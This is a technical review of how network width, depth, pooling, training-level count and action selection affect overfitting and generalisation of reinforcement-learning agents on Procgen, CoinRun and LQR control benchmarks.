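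The wider networks scored significantly higher on new levels. The improvement was fairly consistent across the games, although some benefited more than others. Cobbe and colleagues show the training and test scores as curves, with no table of final values. Their conclusion is about the test scores, and they do not say whether the gap between training and test scores shrank. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that wider networks also overfit less.

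Part of the improvement came from better learning. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same networks on the full range of levels, where an agent can rarely benefit from memorising a level, and the wider networks still learned faster. Every network stopped training after 200 million steps, so the narrow networks may have had more left to learn, and longer training might have reduced the difference. The wider networks also used more computation per step, since four times the channels require about 16 times the computation in most convolutional layers.

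Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, so its low test scores are weak evidence about how well it generalises. Including it makes the advantage of larger networks look greater than it does with the three IMPALA networks alone.

The widest network may also be less than the estimated 16 times the size of the narrowest. That estimate is about right for the convolutional layers, but the fully connected layer after them holds 84% of the narrowest network's weights. If that layer kept its usual 256 units, its weights grew only fourfold, and the whole network grew about sixfold.

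Other settings can matter as much as width. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe a competition in which teams could train on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps. The organisers' PPO agent had a normalised score of 0.20 on new levels. One team kept the basic PPO algorithm and reached 0.53 by tuning its settings, adding a penalty on large weights, and adjusting the number and size of the residual blocks. The team made all these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from network size.

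The Procgen researchers tried other batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data and found no further obvious gains, which makes it less likely that poor settings lowered the scores of networks of one particular width. Network design also still affected performance at larger widths. In the 2025 paper *Impoola*, averaging each feature map before the fully connected layer gave a score on new levels 17% higher than that of a standard network with more parameters.

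### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of Procgen training levels, using seven sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained the standard IMPALA network for 200 million steps on each set, with four seeds. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. OpenAI's announcement of the games, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels to generalise to new ones. Closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games.

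The comparison of widths used 500 levels, near the point where generalisation begins and a better network has a lot of room to improve. On CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN's advantage over Nature-CNN was small or absent with 100 levels, greatest with 4,000, and smaller again with an unlimited number. The effect of width on Procgen could vary similarly, so a result with 500 levels may not hold for much smaller or larger training sets.

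The number of training levels required also depends on the game. In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues also tested IMPALA-CNN with an added memory component on RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it and needs memory to explore. After training on 16,000 mazes, the agent scored 99.2 on those mazes and 87.5 on new ones. The gap fell below 1 point only with 64,000 mazes, whereas IMPALA-CNN needed 8,000 levels to reach a gap that small on CoinRun.

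### Why more levels can raise the training score

In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Nature-CNN followed this pattern on CoinRun at first. Its training score fell from 99.5 with 100 levels to 88.9 with 8,000, then rose slightly with more levels.

The rise was much larger in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game in which the agent has to collect several coins scattered across a level. The researchers trained the agent for 2 billion steps.

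| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 100 training levels, the agent scored well in training but very poorly on new levels. With 1,600, it could no longer memorise the levels as thoroughly, and it had not yet learned to play as well in general as it did with more levels. Beyond 1,600, adding levels raised its scores on both training and new levels.

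Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set of levels contains easy ones, where the agent finds rewards early and learns skills that help it on harder ones. They found the same rise in many Procgen games. In eight of the games, they instead trained the agent on a single difficult level where random play almost never leads to a reward. The agent had nothing to learn from, and its average return was still zero after 200 million steps.

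This makes the training score an ambiguous measure of memorisation. In the mazes with random rewards, an agent could earn a high training score only by memorising, but in CoinRun it may do well on a training level because of a skill it learned on other levels. IMPALA-CNN scored 98.0 on 16,000 training levels and Nature-CNN scored 89.2. This 8.8-point gap was mostly general skill, since it carried over to new levels almost in full. A larger network's higher training score on a large set of levels is therefore not evidence that it memorised more.

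### Comparing scores with random play

Even random button presses earn some reward in many games, so a test score also needs a reference point. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should compare both training and test scores with a random floor. The floor is the average return of a policy that picks each action with equal probability, run on the same levels and scored the same way.

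Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 others. Each agent used either the standard IMPALA-CNN or a variant that combines feature maps from all three blocks, with three seeds for each network. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the usual length for easy levels.

The study also compared two ways of choosing actions during the test. Sampling picks an action at random according to the policy's probabilities, as in training. Greedy selection always picks the most probable action. The table gives the results for five of the games, averaged over both networks.

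| Game | Random floor on test levels | Test score, sampled | Test score, greedy | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |

With sampled actions, the generalisation gaps in Miner and Heist were almost identical, but the agents generalised only in Miner, where the test score was five times that of random play. In Heist, where the agent has to find keys and steal a gem, the score on new levels was statistically indistinguishable from random play.

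Longer training widened the gap in Heist without improving the test score. In runs of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game, the training score rose to 6.94, well above its floor of 3.54. The test score was 3.00, still close to its floor of 3.15. The agents had learned something about their 200 training levels that did not measurably help them on new ones.

### Sampled and greedy actions

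The same network can look competent or worse than random depending on how it chooses actions. In Miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 on new levels, but the greedy policy scored 0.60, below the random-play floor of 1.17. All six trained agents showed this pattern. Greedy choice helped in FruitBot, however, and made little difference in StarPilot, so no fixed correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

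A greedy policy can do badly because it repeats its mistakes. If an action leaves the picture unchanged, for instance because the character is walking into a wall, a greedy policy without memory will choose the same action again, whereas a sampled policy will eventually try something else. One of the top teams in the competition that Mohanty and colleagues describe found that its greedy agents got stuck this way, but that sampling made them act too randomly and die early. The team kept sampling but shifted more of the probability towards the most likely actions, which improved scores in every game.

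Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions were the cause. Procgen has 15 actions, but several often have the same effect. A policy may therefore split its preference for moving left among three equivalent actions, leaving a less favoured move with the highest single probability. Combining the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the greedy scores in Miner or Heist above the floor. This makes repeated mistakes a more likely explanation but does not prove it.

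Keshari then audited the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine, the test code inherits sampling from the training code or a default setting, with no explicit choice between sampling and greedy actions.

Six of the projects, including the original Procgen code, also report test scores as running averages collected during training, so each score mixes several versions of the policy. In OpenAI's instructions for reproducing the 500-level experiment, half of the parallel workers train the policy while the other half test it. The CoinRun study instead scored each final agent separately.

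Keshari does not claim that any published score is wrong. The six projects measure training and test scores in the same way, so the gaps between those scores do not come from a difference in measurement. Sampling actions also tests the policy that the algorithm trained.

### What the floor means for comparisons of size

The action rule could still affect a comparison between network sizes. A network that learns slowly may still spread its probabilities widely when training stops, so sampling makes its play more random than that of a network with more concentrated probabilities. This could explain some of the wider networks' lead on Procgen. Scoring each width with both sampled and greedy actions would help measure the effect, although the results from Miner show that greedy scores can also be misleading.

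The random floor matters most when researchers compare gaps. In BossFight, a shooting game with a maximum score of 13, Keshari's two networks had these sampled scores after 8 million steps:

| Network | Parameters | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IMPALA-CNN | 622,000 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variant with combined feature maps | 521,000 | 2.98 | 2.35 | 0.62 |

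The standard network's gap is close to zero because it had barely learned to play. Random play scores 0.09 on the test levels. The variant's gap is twelve times as wide, but its test score is six times as high, so ranking the two networks by gap would put the worse player first.

On Heist, by contrast, the standard network had a gap of 4.47 after 25 million steps and the smaller variant had a gap of 3.41, a statistically significant difference. But their test scores were about 2.7 and 3.3, and neither was clearly different from the floor of 3.15. Keshari calls such a difference a real measurement but weak evidence about generalisation.

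Beating random play is also a low standard. In DodgeBall, Keshari's agents scored 1.09 on new levels, above the 0.47 of random play but below the 1.5 that an agent could reach without seeing the screen. The Procgen study's normalised scores use that stricter reference as their zero, so the comparison of widths doesn't count trivial rewards as skill. However, an average over 16 games can still hide one in which no network generalised. Keshari reads the original study's curve for easy Heist levels as ending near a score of 2, no better than random play.

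Keshari's agents were weaker than those in most published work, with an average normalised score of 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps. Fully trained agents usually put more probability on a single action, so the choice between sampling and greedy actions should matter less for them. Longer training does not solve the problem with small gaps if a network fails to learn, because it can still score similarly poorly on training and new levels. Nature-CNN may well have had the smallest gap of the four networks in the Procgen study.

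## Overfitting to irrelevant parts of the observation

New CoinRun and Procgen levels differ from the training levels in many ways, including their layouts, enemies and backgrounds, so it is hard to tell what a network has memorised. Song and colleagues isolated one kind of overfitting, which they call observational overfitting, where an agent relies on details of the observation that correlate with success in the training levels but have nothing to do with the task. In their experiments, larger networks often overfitted less, and in one test the network with the most parameters memorised the least.

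### Learning from a scoreboard

The study's motivating example is the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the character mostly runs to the right. The researchers trained agents on 47 levels, with rewards for horizontal progress, until the agents scored about 5,000, then tested them on 11 other levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and score in the corner and background objects such as clouds.

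These details help the agent in training. The game is predictable, so on a familiar level the clock indicates where the character is and what comes next. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training score of 5,000. On a new level, the same clock time goes with different obstacles.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test score from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN. Both gains are larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 40. The test scores were still only about a quarter of the training score, so the scoreboard explains a small part of the gap between training and test scores.

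### Separating useful from useless information

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Song and colleagues kept the physics and rewards the same in every level and changed only what the agent observes. In level θ, the agent in state s receives the observation

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f is the same in every level, like the appearance of the character and the obstacles, while g_θ differs between levels, like a changing background. The function h combines the two. In these experiments, it places them side by side.

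A policy that uses only f earns the same return on every level, so any generalisation gap must come from g. Because g is computed from the state and isn't just random noise, it can contain everything the agent needs to act well on a training level, as the timer did in Sonic.

Because f and g always occupy the same positions, an experimenter could solve most of the problem by penalising the weights applied to g. Song and colleagues found that penalties on the first layer helped substantially. But they were mainly interested in implicit regularisation, which involves no such penalty, so they kept the training settings fixed and varied only the network.

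### Many optimal policies for one level

The simplest version uses the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem in which each new state is a linear function of the last state and action:

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ

The agent minimises a cost that grows with the squares of the state and the action, so it has to bring the state close to zero without using large actions. It observes two projections of the state and multiplies them by a matrix of weights, K, to get its action:

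oₜ = [W_c sₜ ; W_θ sₜ], aₜ = Koₜ

The matrix W_c is the same in every level, and W_θ is random and specific to one level. By default, the useful projection has 100 dimensions and the useless one has 1,000. Each preserves all the information in the state.

Suppose that an agent with direct access to the state would do best with the action Ps. The policy that works on every level recovers the state from the useful projection and ignores the other. On a single level, however, the agent can take a share α of its action from the useful projection and the rest from the useless one:

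K = [αP W_cᵀ, (1 − α)P W_θᵀ]

Multiplying either projection by its own transpose gives back the state, so the two parts of the policy add up to αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps. Every value of α is therefore optimal on that level. A new level has a different useless projection, which the second part of the policy turns into something close to random. With α = 0.5, the agent then applies about half of the correct action plus a disturbance.

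### What gradient descent leaves behind

Song and colleagues worked out the result exactly for a problem with one time step. The starting state has n random components, the action is added to it, and the cost is half the squared length of the result. A perfect policy cancels the starting state and has a cost of zero. If W stands for the two projections stacked together, the gradient on one level is

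∇C = (I + KW)Wᵀ

Each training step is a matrix times Wᵀ, so it can change the policy in only n of the n + p directions, where p is the number of useless dimensions. In the other p directions, the weights keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect the policy's actions on the training level, because observations there have no component in those directions. Observations on a new level do, so the random weights affect the policy's actions there.

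With m training levels whose useless projections do not overlap, the expected cost on new levels is the sum of two terms. In simplified form, they are

E₁ = n/(2(m + 1)²) × (1 + nm/p)

E₂ = (ψ²n²/2) × ((m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p))

where ψ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. E₁ is the cost of the solution with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. That solution takes a share m/(m + 1) of its action from the useful projection, which is half with one training level and ten elevenths with ten. E₂ is the cost of the leftover starting weights.

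For n = 10, p = 1,000, ψ = 1 and ten training levels, E₁ is about 0.05 and E₂ is 50. Doing nothing would give a cost of only 5. Nearly all the overfitting in this example comes from the starting weights, and making them a tenth as large would cut E₂ to 0.5. Increasing the number of levels to 100 also reduces the total cost, to about 1, because the training observations then cover all 1,000 useless dimensions.

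In the full problem, with many time steps, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of useless dimensions, so four times as many dimensions doubled it. The one-step formula does not include this growth.

### Extra layers without extra expressive power

The researchers then replaced the single matrix K with a product of matrices, K₀K₁…Kⱼ, which is a deep network with no non-linear functions. A product of matrices is also a matrix, so the deeper policy cannot compute anything that a single layer could not. Even so, adding 100 × 100 layers reduced the generalisation gap, as did widening a two-layer policy. The weights of the combined policy also became smaller overall.

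Extra layers can affect training even when the policy is a single number, k. If k is written as a product uv, small gradient steps on u and v move k at u² + v² times the speed of steps on k itself. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, gives a one-dimensional control problem with the cost (1 + k²)/(2k), which is lowest at k = 1. If u and v are equal, the factor is 2k, so k moves at 20 times the speed when k = 10 and at one fifth of the speed when k = 0.1. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) describes a similar rescaling in controllers with non-linear units.

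In Sontag's problem only one value of k is optimal, so the extra factor changes the speed of training but not the result. When many policies are optimal on the training levels, as in the LQR problem with useless dimensions, a different training path can lead to a different policy, and some generalise better than others.

The starting weights may explain part of the benefit of depth. In these experiments, each layer started as an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.5, so every added layer halved the size of the starting policy. Leftover starting weights caused most of the overfitting in the one-step example, so a smaller starting policy should reduce it. Widening a layer does not shrink the starting policy this way, so the benefit of width needs another explanation.

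### Replications with more and stronger distractors

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) repeated the LQR comparison using the original study's code. The state and the useful projection each had 20 dimensions, and the useless projection had 1,000. A single-layer policy for this problem has about 20,000 weights, and the paper's two-layer version has about 208,000. The table gives the average cost on new levels over ten runs. A policy with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1.

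| Training levels | One layer | Two layers | Share of excess cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 18% |
| 3 | 90.0 | 75.3 | 25% |
| 4 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 26% |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 47% |

The second layer reduced the excess cost with every training set, but by less than half even with ten levels. It helped most when overfitting was mildest. With five training levels, it removed 70% of the excess cost when there were 100 useless dimensions and 25% when there were 2,000. Sonar and colleagues designed a method to find policies that suit all the training levels at once. It did better in the harder cases, with a cost of 52.3 for five levels and 1,000 useless dimensions.

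Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) report a less favourable result in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They made the useful projection ten times weaker and trained on two levels. The two-layer policy was optimal in training, but on new levels its cost exceeded the best possible by about 25, with either 500 or 10,000 useless dimensions. The excess fell to about 0.03 when they added a training objective that gives two observations the same internal representation if the best actions, now and later, are the same. Computing that objective requires the optimal policies for the training levels, or good approximations of them.

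The one-step problem suggests why a preference for small weights failed here. If the useful projection is scaled by a factor c, the solution with the smallest weights takes this share of its action from it:

share = mc²/(1 + mc²)

With two training levels and c = 1, the share is two thirds. With c = 0.1, it is only 2%, because using a weak signal requires large weights. The formula applies to a single layer whose weights start at zero, so it is only a rough guide to the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But it shows that the solution with the smallest weights does not always ignore irrelevant details.

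The preference for small weights may not hold in longer control problems either. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied linear policies trained from a few starting states and tested on others. They proved that policy gradient does not in general find the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, although gradient descent does in ordinary linear regression when it starts from zero. The policy's performance from new starting states depended on how much of the state space the system visited during training. The policy did not extrapolate at all when the system explored too little, but it could extrapolate perfectly in a system they built to encourage exploration.

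These results leave the effect of depth in non-linear networks largely unexplained. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), rigorous analysis of implicit regularisation is still mostly limited to simple settings.

### Width, depth and activation in control tasks

Song and colleagues next applied the same construction to standard control tasks with non-linear physics, such as CartPole and steering simulated robots. The agent received 30 useful numbers and 100 useless ones, and trained with PPO on ten levels. The basic policy had two hidden layers of 128 units. During training, its test score improved noticeably on CartPole and Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, but not on some other tasks.

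The effect of network size depended on the task and on the activation, the non-linear function that each unit applies. The experiments compared ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Adding tanh layers improved generalisation on CartPole, and widening a ReLU network improved it on Swimmer. Tanh networks generalised better than ReLU networks fairly consistently across the tasks.

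Adding more tanh layers could lower the training score on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so the gradient can shrink towards zero as it passes back through many layers, and the early layers then barely learn. Residual ReLU layers avoided much of this problem and also improved generalisation.

The maze study had found no comparable benefit from changing the architecture of ordinary networks in this way. In a workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues suggest that the benefit may arise mainly when the overfitting comes from the observation. They also leave open whether it extends to value-based methods such as DQN. *DR3* argues that implicit regularisation could harm generalisation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data.

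To test convolutional networks, the researchers turned the state into an 84 × 84 image. Deconvolutional networks, which expand a few numbers into an image, generated one half from f and the other from g. IMPALA-Large generalised best, followed by IMPALA-CNN and then Nature-CNN, the same order as on CoinRun. The images show no characters or obstacles, so this order cannot depend on features found only in game graphics. They do, however, contain local patterns, which suit convolutional networks in general.

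### Memorising from the useless half alone

A test in which the agent sees only g most directly challenges the idea that more parameters mean more memorisation. No policy can decode every possible g, so what the agent learns on the training levels is of no use on new ones. As in the mazes with random rewards, the agent can get a high training score only by memorising. It has to recognise the level from the picture and use that level's projection to choose its actions.

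On Swimmer, Nature-CNN memorised the most and IMPALA-Large the least. The limits were sharper when the underlying task was LQR.

| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-Large | 823,000 | – | 2 |

Song and colleagues attribute the result to implicit regularisation from the extra residual blocks. The networks with more parameters memorised less, which is good evidence that parameter count alone does not determine memorisation. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the networks also differ in design. Nature-CNN memorised at least six times as many levels as IMPALA-CNN, although the two have almost the same number of parameters.

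A shortage of weights probably doesn't explain why IMPALA-Large failed on two levels. The projections are linear and a picture has thousands of pixels, so even a single layer of weights could in general fit both levels perfectly. The failure must come from the architecture or from the solutions training can find with it.

This could be a preference for simple solutions, as the researchers suggest, or a failure to optimise, since a network that could learn nothing from such pictures would also appear to memorise least. All three networks reached the maximum training reward in the control tasks when the pictures included the useful half, which counts against a general failure to optimise. However, learning was easier there because the useful half was the same in every level. Training each network on a single level with only g visible would be a better check, since the network would not have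 to memorise different levels.

The limits in the table also do not carry over to ordinary games. On CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN both fitted 100 training levels almost perfectly. Residual networks can therefore fit many levels when the game provides more usable information than an arbitrary projection. *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, a later talk by Song, Jiang and colleagues, describes the implicit regularisation in the memorisation test as very strong but lists its explanation as an open question.

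### Image classifiers on 100 CoinRun levels

The table gives the full results for the networks that Song and colleagues trained on 100 CoinRun levels. Most of these networks are image classifiers. The maximum score is 10.

| Network | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, IMPALA-Large with batch normalisation | 10.0 | 5.5 |
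| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Thirteen of the 16 networks reached the maximum training score, so training performance cannot explain most of the differences in test score. Parameter count does not explain them either. MobileNet-v1 scored 5.5 on new levels and VGG-16 scored 3.0, although in their usual forms for classifying photographs MobileNet-v1 has about 4 million parameters and VGG-16 has about 138 million.

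The lowest test scores may reflect no transfer. Random play averages about 3.3 on the easy levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, although that version is not identical to the one used for these scores. The Relational Memory Core, which had the lowest score, applies attention directly to the pixels, without convolutional layers. Song and colleagues take its result as a sign that good generalisation on CoinRun depends heavily on suitable convolutional layers.

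Another CoinRun experiment compared fully connected networks of different sizes, which received a 32 × 32 picture as a list of 3,072 numbers. Larger networks again scored higher. But these agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so they had no small, fixed set to memorise. The result therefore shows that larger networks learned the game better, but not that they memorised less.

### Why weight norms did not predict the gap

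If larger networks generalise better because training leads them to simpler policies, some measure of simplicity should predict the generalisation gap. Many bounds from supervised learning use the norms of the weights, such as the spectral norm, which is the most a layer can stretch an input. These bounds often multiply the norms of all the layers, which can greatly overestimate the norm of the whole policy. For example, two layers with a norm of 2 each can combine into a policy with a norm of 1, but the product of their norms is 4.

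In the LQR experiments, adding layers reduced both the generalisation gap and the norm of the combined policy, but the bounds the researchers tried grew too quickly to predict the change. Some measures that work for deeper networks in supervised learning also failed. When the researchers varied the width, only the product of the layers' nuclear norms followed the gap. A layer's nuclear norm is the sum of how much it stretches inputs in each direction.

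On CoinRun, the researchers tried a measure based on margins. A margin is the difference between a network's score for the action it chose and its score for the next best action, and they normalised it by dividing by a measure of the network's weights. In supervised learning, larger normalised margins tend to go with better generalisation. In these experiments, the normalised margins shrank as the fully connected networks grew, because the weight measure increased so much, even though the larger networks played better. A more basic limitation in reinforcement learning is that margins describe single decisions, and a policy can be overconfident in some states and still earn a high return over the whole episode.

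## Network design against parameter count on Procgen

Widening IMPALA-CNN raised its scores on new Procgen levels, but it added weights throughout the network, so the result does not show which weights helped. Later studies varied the network's design as well as its size. The evidence suggests that the standard network generalises worse because of the layer that contains most of its parameters.

### The layer after flattening

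IMPALA-CNN's convolutional layers turn a 64 × 64 pixel picture into feature maps, one per channel, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. The network then flattens the maps into one long row of numbers and passes it to a fully connected layer with 256 units. That layer has a separate weight for every combination of channel, grid square and unit. Unlike the convolutional filters, it therefore has to learn what an enemy means separately for each of the 64 squares.

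Such a layer makes it easy to memorise layouts, because a unit can respond to a wall in one square and a gap in another, and that combination may occur in only one training level. The policy can then repeat the moves that worked in that level.

The network in *Impoola*, called Impoola-CNN, replaces flattening with global average pooling, a standard step in image classifiers. Pooling reduces each feature map F of height H and width W to its average:

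g = (1/HW) × Σ Fᵢⱼ

The researchers got the idea from a programming mistake. While testing a method that removes weights during training, they accidentally shrank only one layer, the one after flattening, to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well.

After pooling, the fully connected layer receives one number per channel and has no direct information about which square a feature was in. The agent can still dodge an enemy because the convolutional filters can detect, before pooling, an enemy just to the right of the character. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, calculate that each number in the final grid can depend on a region 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole picture. Some information about absolute position also survives pooling because filters behave differently at the edges of the picture.

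For a network with twice the usual number of channels, the final stack has 64 maps, and the fully connected layer has this many weights:

flattened: 8 × 8 × 64 × 256 = 1,048,576

pooled: 64 × 256 = 16,384

The convolutional layers have 388,736 parameters in both versions. Pooling reduces the total, including the output layers, from 1,441,680 to 409,488, and the fully connected layer's share from 73% to 4%. It reduces computation by less than 1%, because the convolutional layers account for nearly all of it. The same counting method gives the totals at other widths.

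| Width | IMPALA-CNN parameters | Impoola-CNN parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 626,000 | 110,000 |
| ×2 | 1,442,000 | 409,000 |
| ×3 | 2,451,000 | 902,000 |
| ×4 | 3,653,000 | 1,589,000 |

### Training and test scores with pooling

*Impoola* trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 games for 25 million steps, with five seeds, and tested them on the full range of levels. It summarised the normalised scores with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. The widest Impoola-CNN (×4) scored 17% higher on new levels than the widest IMPALA-CNN tested (×3), with 35% fewer parameters.

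At double width, Impoola-CNN scored only slightly higher than IMPALA-CNN on the easy training levels. IMPALA-CNN's score dropped more on new levels, so most of its disadvantage there came from a wider generalisation gap. When trained on 1,000 hard levels for 100 million steps, Impoola-CNN scored higher on both the training levels and new ones.

Less memorisation cannot fully explain Impoola-CNN's advantage, because it also outperformed IMPALA-CNN when the agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, with less than a third of the parameters. Pooling also raised both training and test scores for DQN agents, although those agents scored far lower than the PPO agents.

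### Games in which position helps

The benefit of pooling depends on whether the camera follows the character. In most Procgen games, the background stays still and the character moves around the picture. In CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper and Caveflyer, the camera keeps the character in the centre. Each square of the picture then always shows the same position relative to the character, such as the ground just ahead, so weights tied to that square can be useful on every level.

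The results partly follow this division. IMPALA-CNN did better than Impoola-CNN in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training, but had no advantage in Caveflyer. On the hard levels of CoinRun and Ninja, its early lead faded and the two networks finished with comparable scores. Impoola-CNN's largest gains came in games with a fixed camera.

To measure the effect of position directly, the researchers took scenes from BigFish, a fixed-camera game in which the agent's fish eats smaller ones. They moved all the fish, but not the background, together by up to eight pixels in each direction. The distances between the fish did not change, so the best action should have stayed roughly the same. IMPALA-CNN's action probabilities changed substantially, but Impoola-CNN's changed much less.

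### Fewer weights or less sensitivity to position

Pooling removes both weights and information about position. One variant in *Impoola* helps separate the two effects. It replaces the average of each feature map with a learned weighted sum, which keeps the next layer as small as in Impoola-CNN but lets the network treat each position differently. This variant remained highly sensitive to position and scored substantially lower than the networks with average pooling. A smaller fully connected layer was therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

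Another variant averaged each map separately over each quarter of the picture, which keeps a rough record of position. It beat IMPALA-CNN in the fixed-camera games, though by less than full pooling did, and matched IMPALA-CNN in the games where the camera follows the character.

Pooling did not improve the older Nature-CNN's scores, though at double width it cut the network from 342,448 parameters to 96,688. The researchers suspect that three convolutional layers are too few, which fits the idea that the layers before pooling must already represent how objects relate to each other. But Nature-CNN scored so poorly with or without pooling that they call the result inconclusive.

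The size of the fully connected layer may still matter. Trumpp and colleagues reduced this layer's output from 256 units to 50 in a triple-width IMPALA-CNN that still used flattening. Training scores fell and test scores rose at both image sizes they tried, as the classical view predicts when a network has less room to memorise. A similar cut to Impoola-CNN also lowered its training score, but improved its test score only slightly, and only with larger images.

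*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents observations as points in a curved space, and the size of the corresponding layer made little difference. The overall test score on Procgen was 0.38 with 32 units, 0.41 with 64, 0.42 with 128 and 0.39 with 512. That agent differs from the standard one in other ways, so the two results do not directly conflict.

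A smaller gap between training and test scores does not necessarily mean a better test score. In StarPilot, a shooting game, Keshari found a significantly smaller gap for the IMPALA variant that combines feature maps than for the standard network. The gap was smaller only because the variant scored lower in training, 28.9 against 31.0, and the two networks did equally well on new levels.

Experiments on Atari also suggest that the layer after flattening hinders larger networks. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Making every layer four times as wide lowered its score. Enlarging only the first fully connected layer, to reach the same total number of parameters, lowered the score by almost as much. With pooling, larger networks scored higher. The Atari agents played the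 same games in training and evaluation, so this experiment mainly shows that the large layer makes training harder. Pooling also improved enlarged Rainbow networks on Procgen.

### Higher image resolution

Procgen normally shows the agent a 64 × 64 pixel image, which is so coarse that it can be hard to see which way the fish in BigFish is facing. Trumpp and colleagues built a version that draws the same scenes at other resolutions without changing the levels, rules or field of view.

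Resolution has very different effects on the two networks' size. If the picture is R pixels wide and the final stack has C maps, IMPALA-CNN's fully connected layer has

(R/8)² × C × 256

weights, so doubling R quadruples them. At triple width, IMPALA-CNN grows from 2.5 million parameters at 64 pixels to 4.4 million at 96 and 5.7 million at 112. Impoola-CNN has 902,352 at every resolution.

The main experiment used five resolutions from 48 to 112 pixels and widths of ×2, ×3 and ×4. As in *Impoola*, the agents trained on 200 easy levels of each game. The researchers tested each agent for 2,500 episodes, drawing a new level from the full range for each episode. Training scores were about 0.9 in most settings, so nearly all the differences between networks appeared on new levels.

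Impoola-CNN's test score rose with resolution at every width. At ×4 width, its generalisation gap shrank from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 pixels, where it reached the study's best test score, 0.674. IMPALA-CNN gained little from higher resolution. Its test score fell as resolution rose at ×2 width, and at ×3 it improved slightly up to 80 pixels and then declined. Its best test score was 0.527, at ×4 width and 80 pixels, which implies a gap of nearly 0.4 if its training score was about 0.9, like Impoola-CNN's.

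Other changes to IMPALA-CNN let it benefit from larger pictures too:

- Adding a fourth group of convolutional layers helped most. It takes the network from 15 convolutional layers to 20 and halves the width and height of the final grid. At 96 pixels and triple width, the deeper network has about 2.2 million parameters, half as many as the original.
- The 50-unit layer helped, and helped more with an added step that rescales its activity.
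- A soft mixture of experts, which processes the grid squares as separate items with shared weights, gained substantially from resolution but scored below Impoola-CNN.
- Larger filters, 5 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, lowered the score at 64 pixels and gave no benefit at 96, although they nearly triple the number of convolutional weights.

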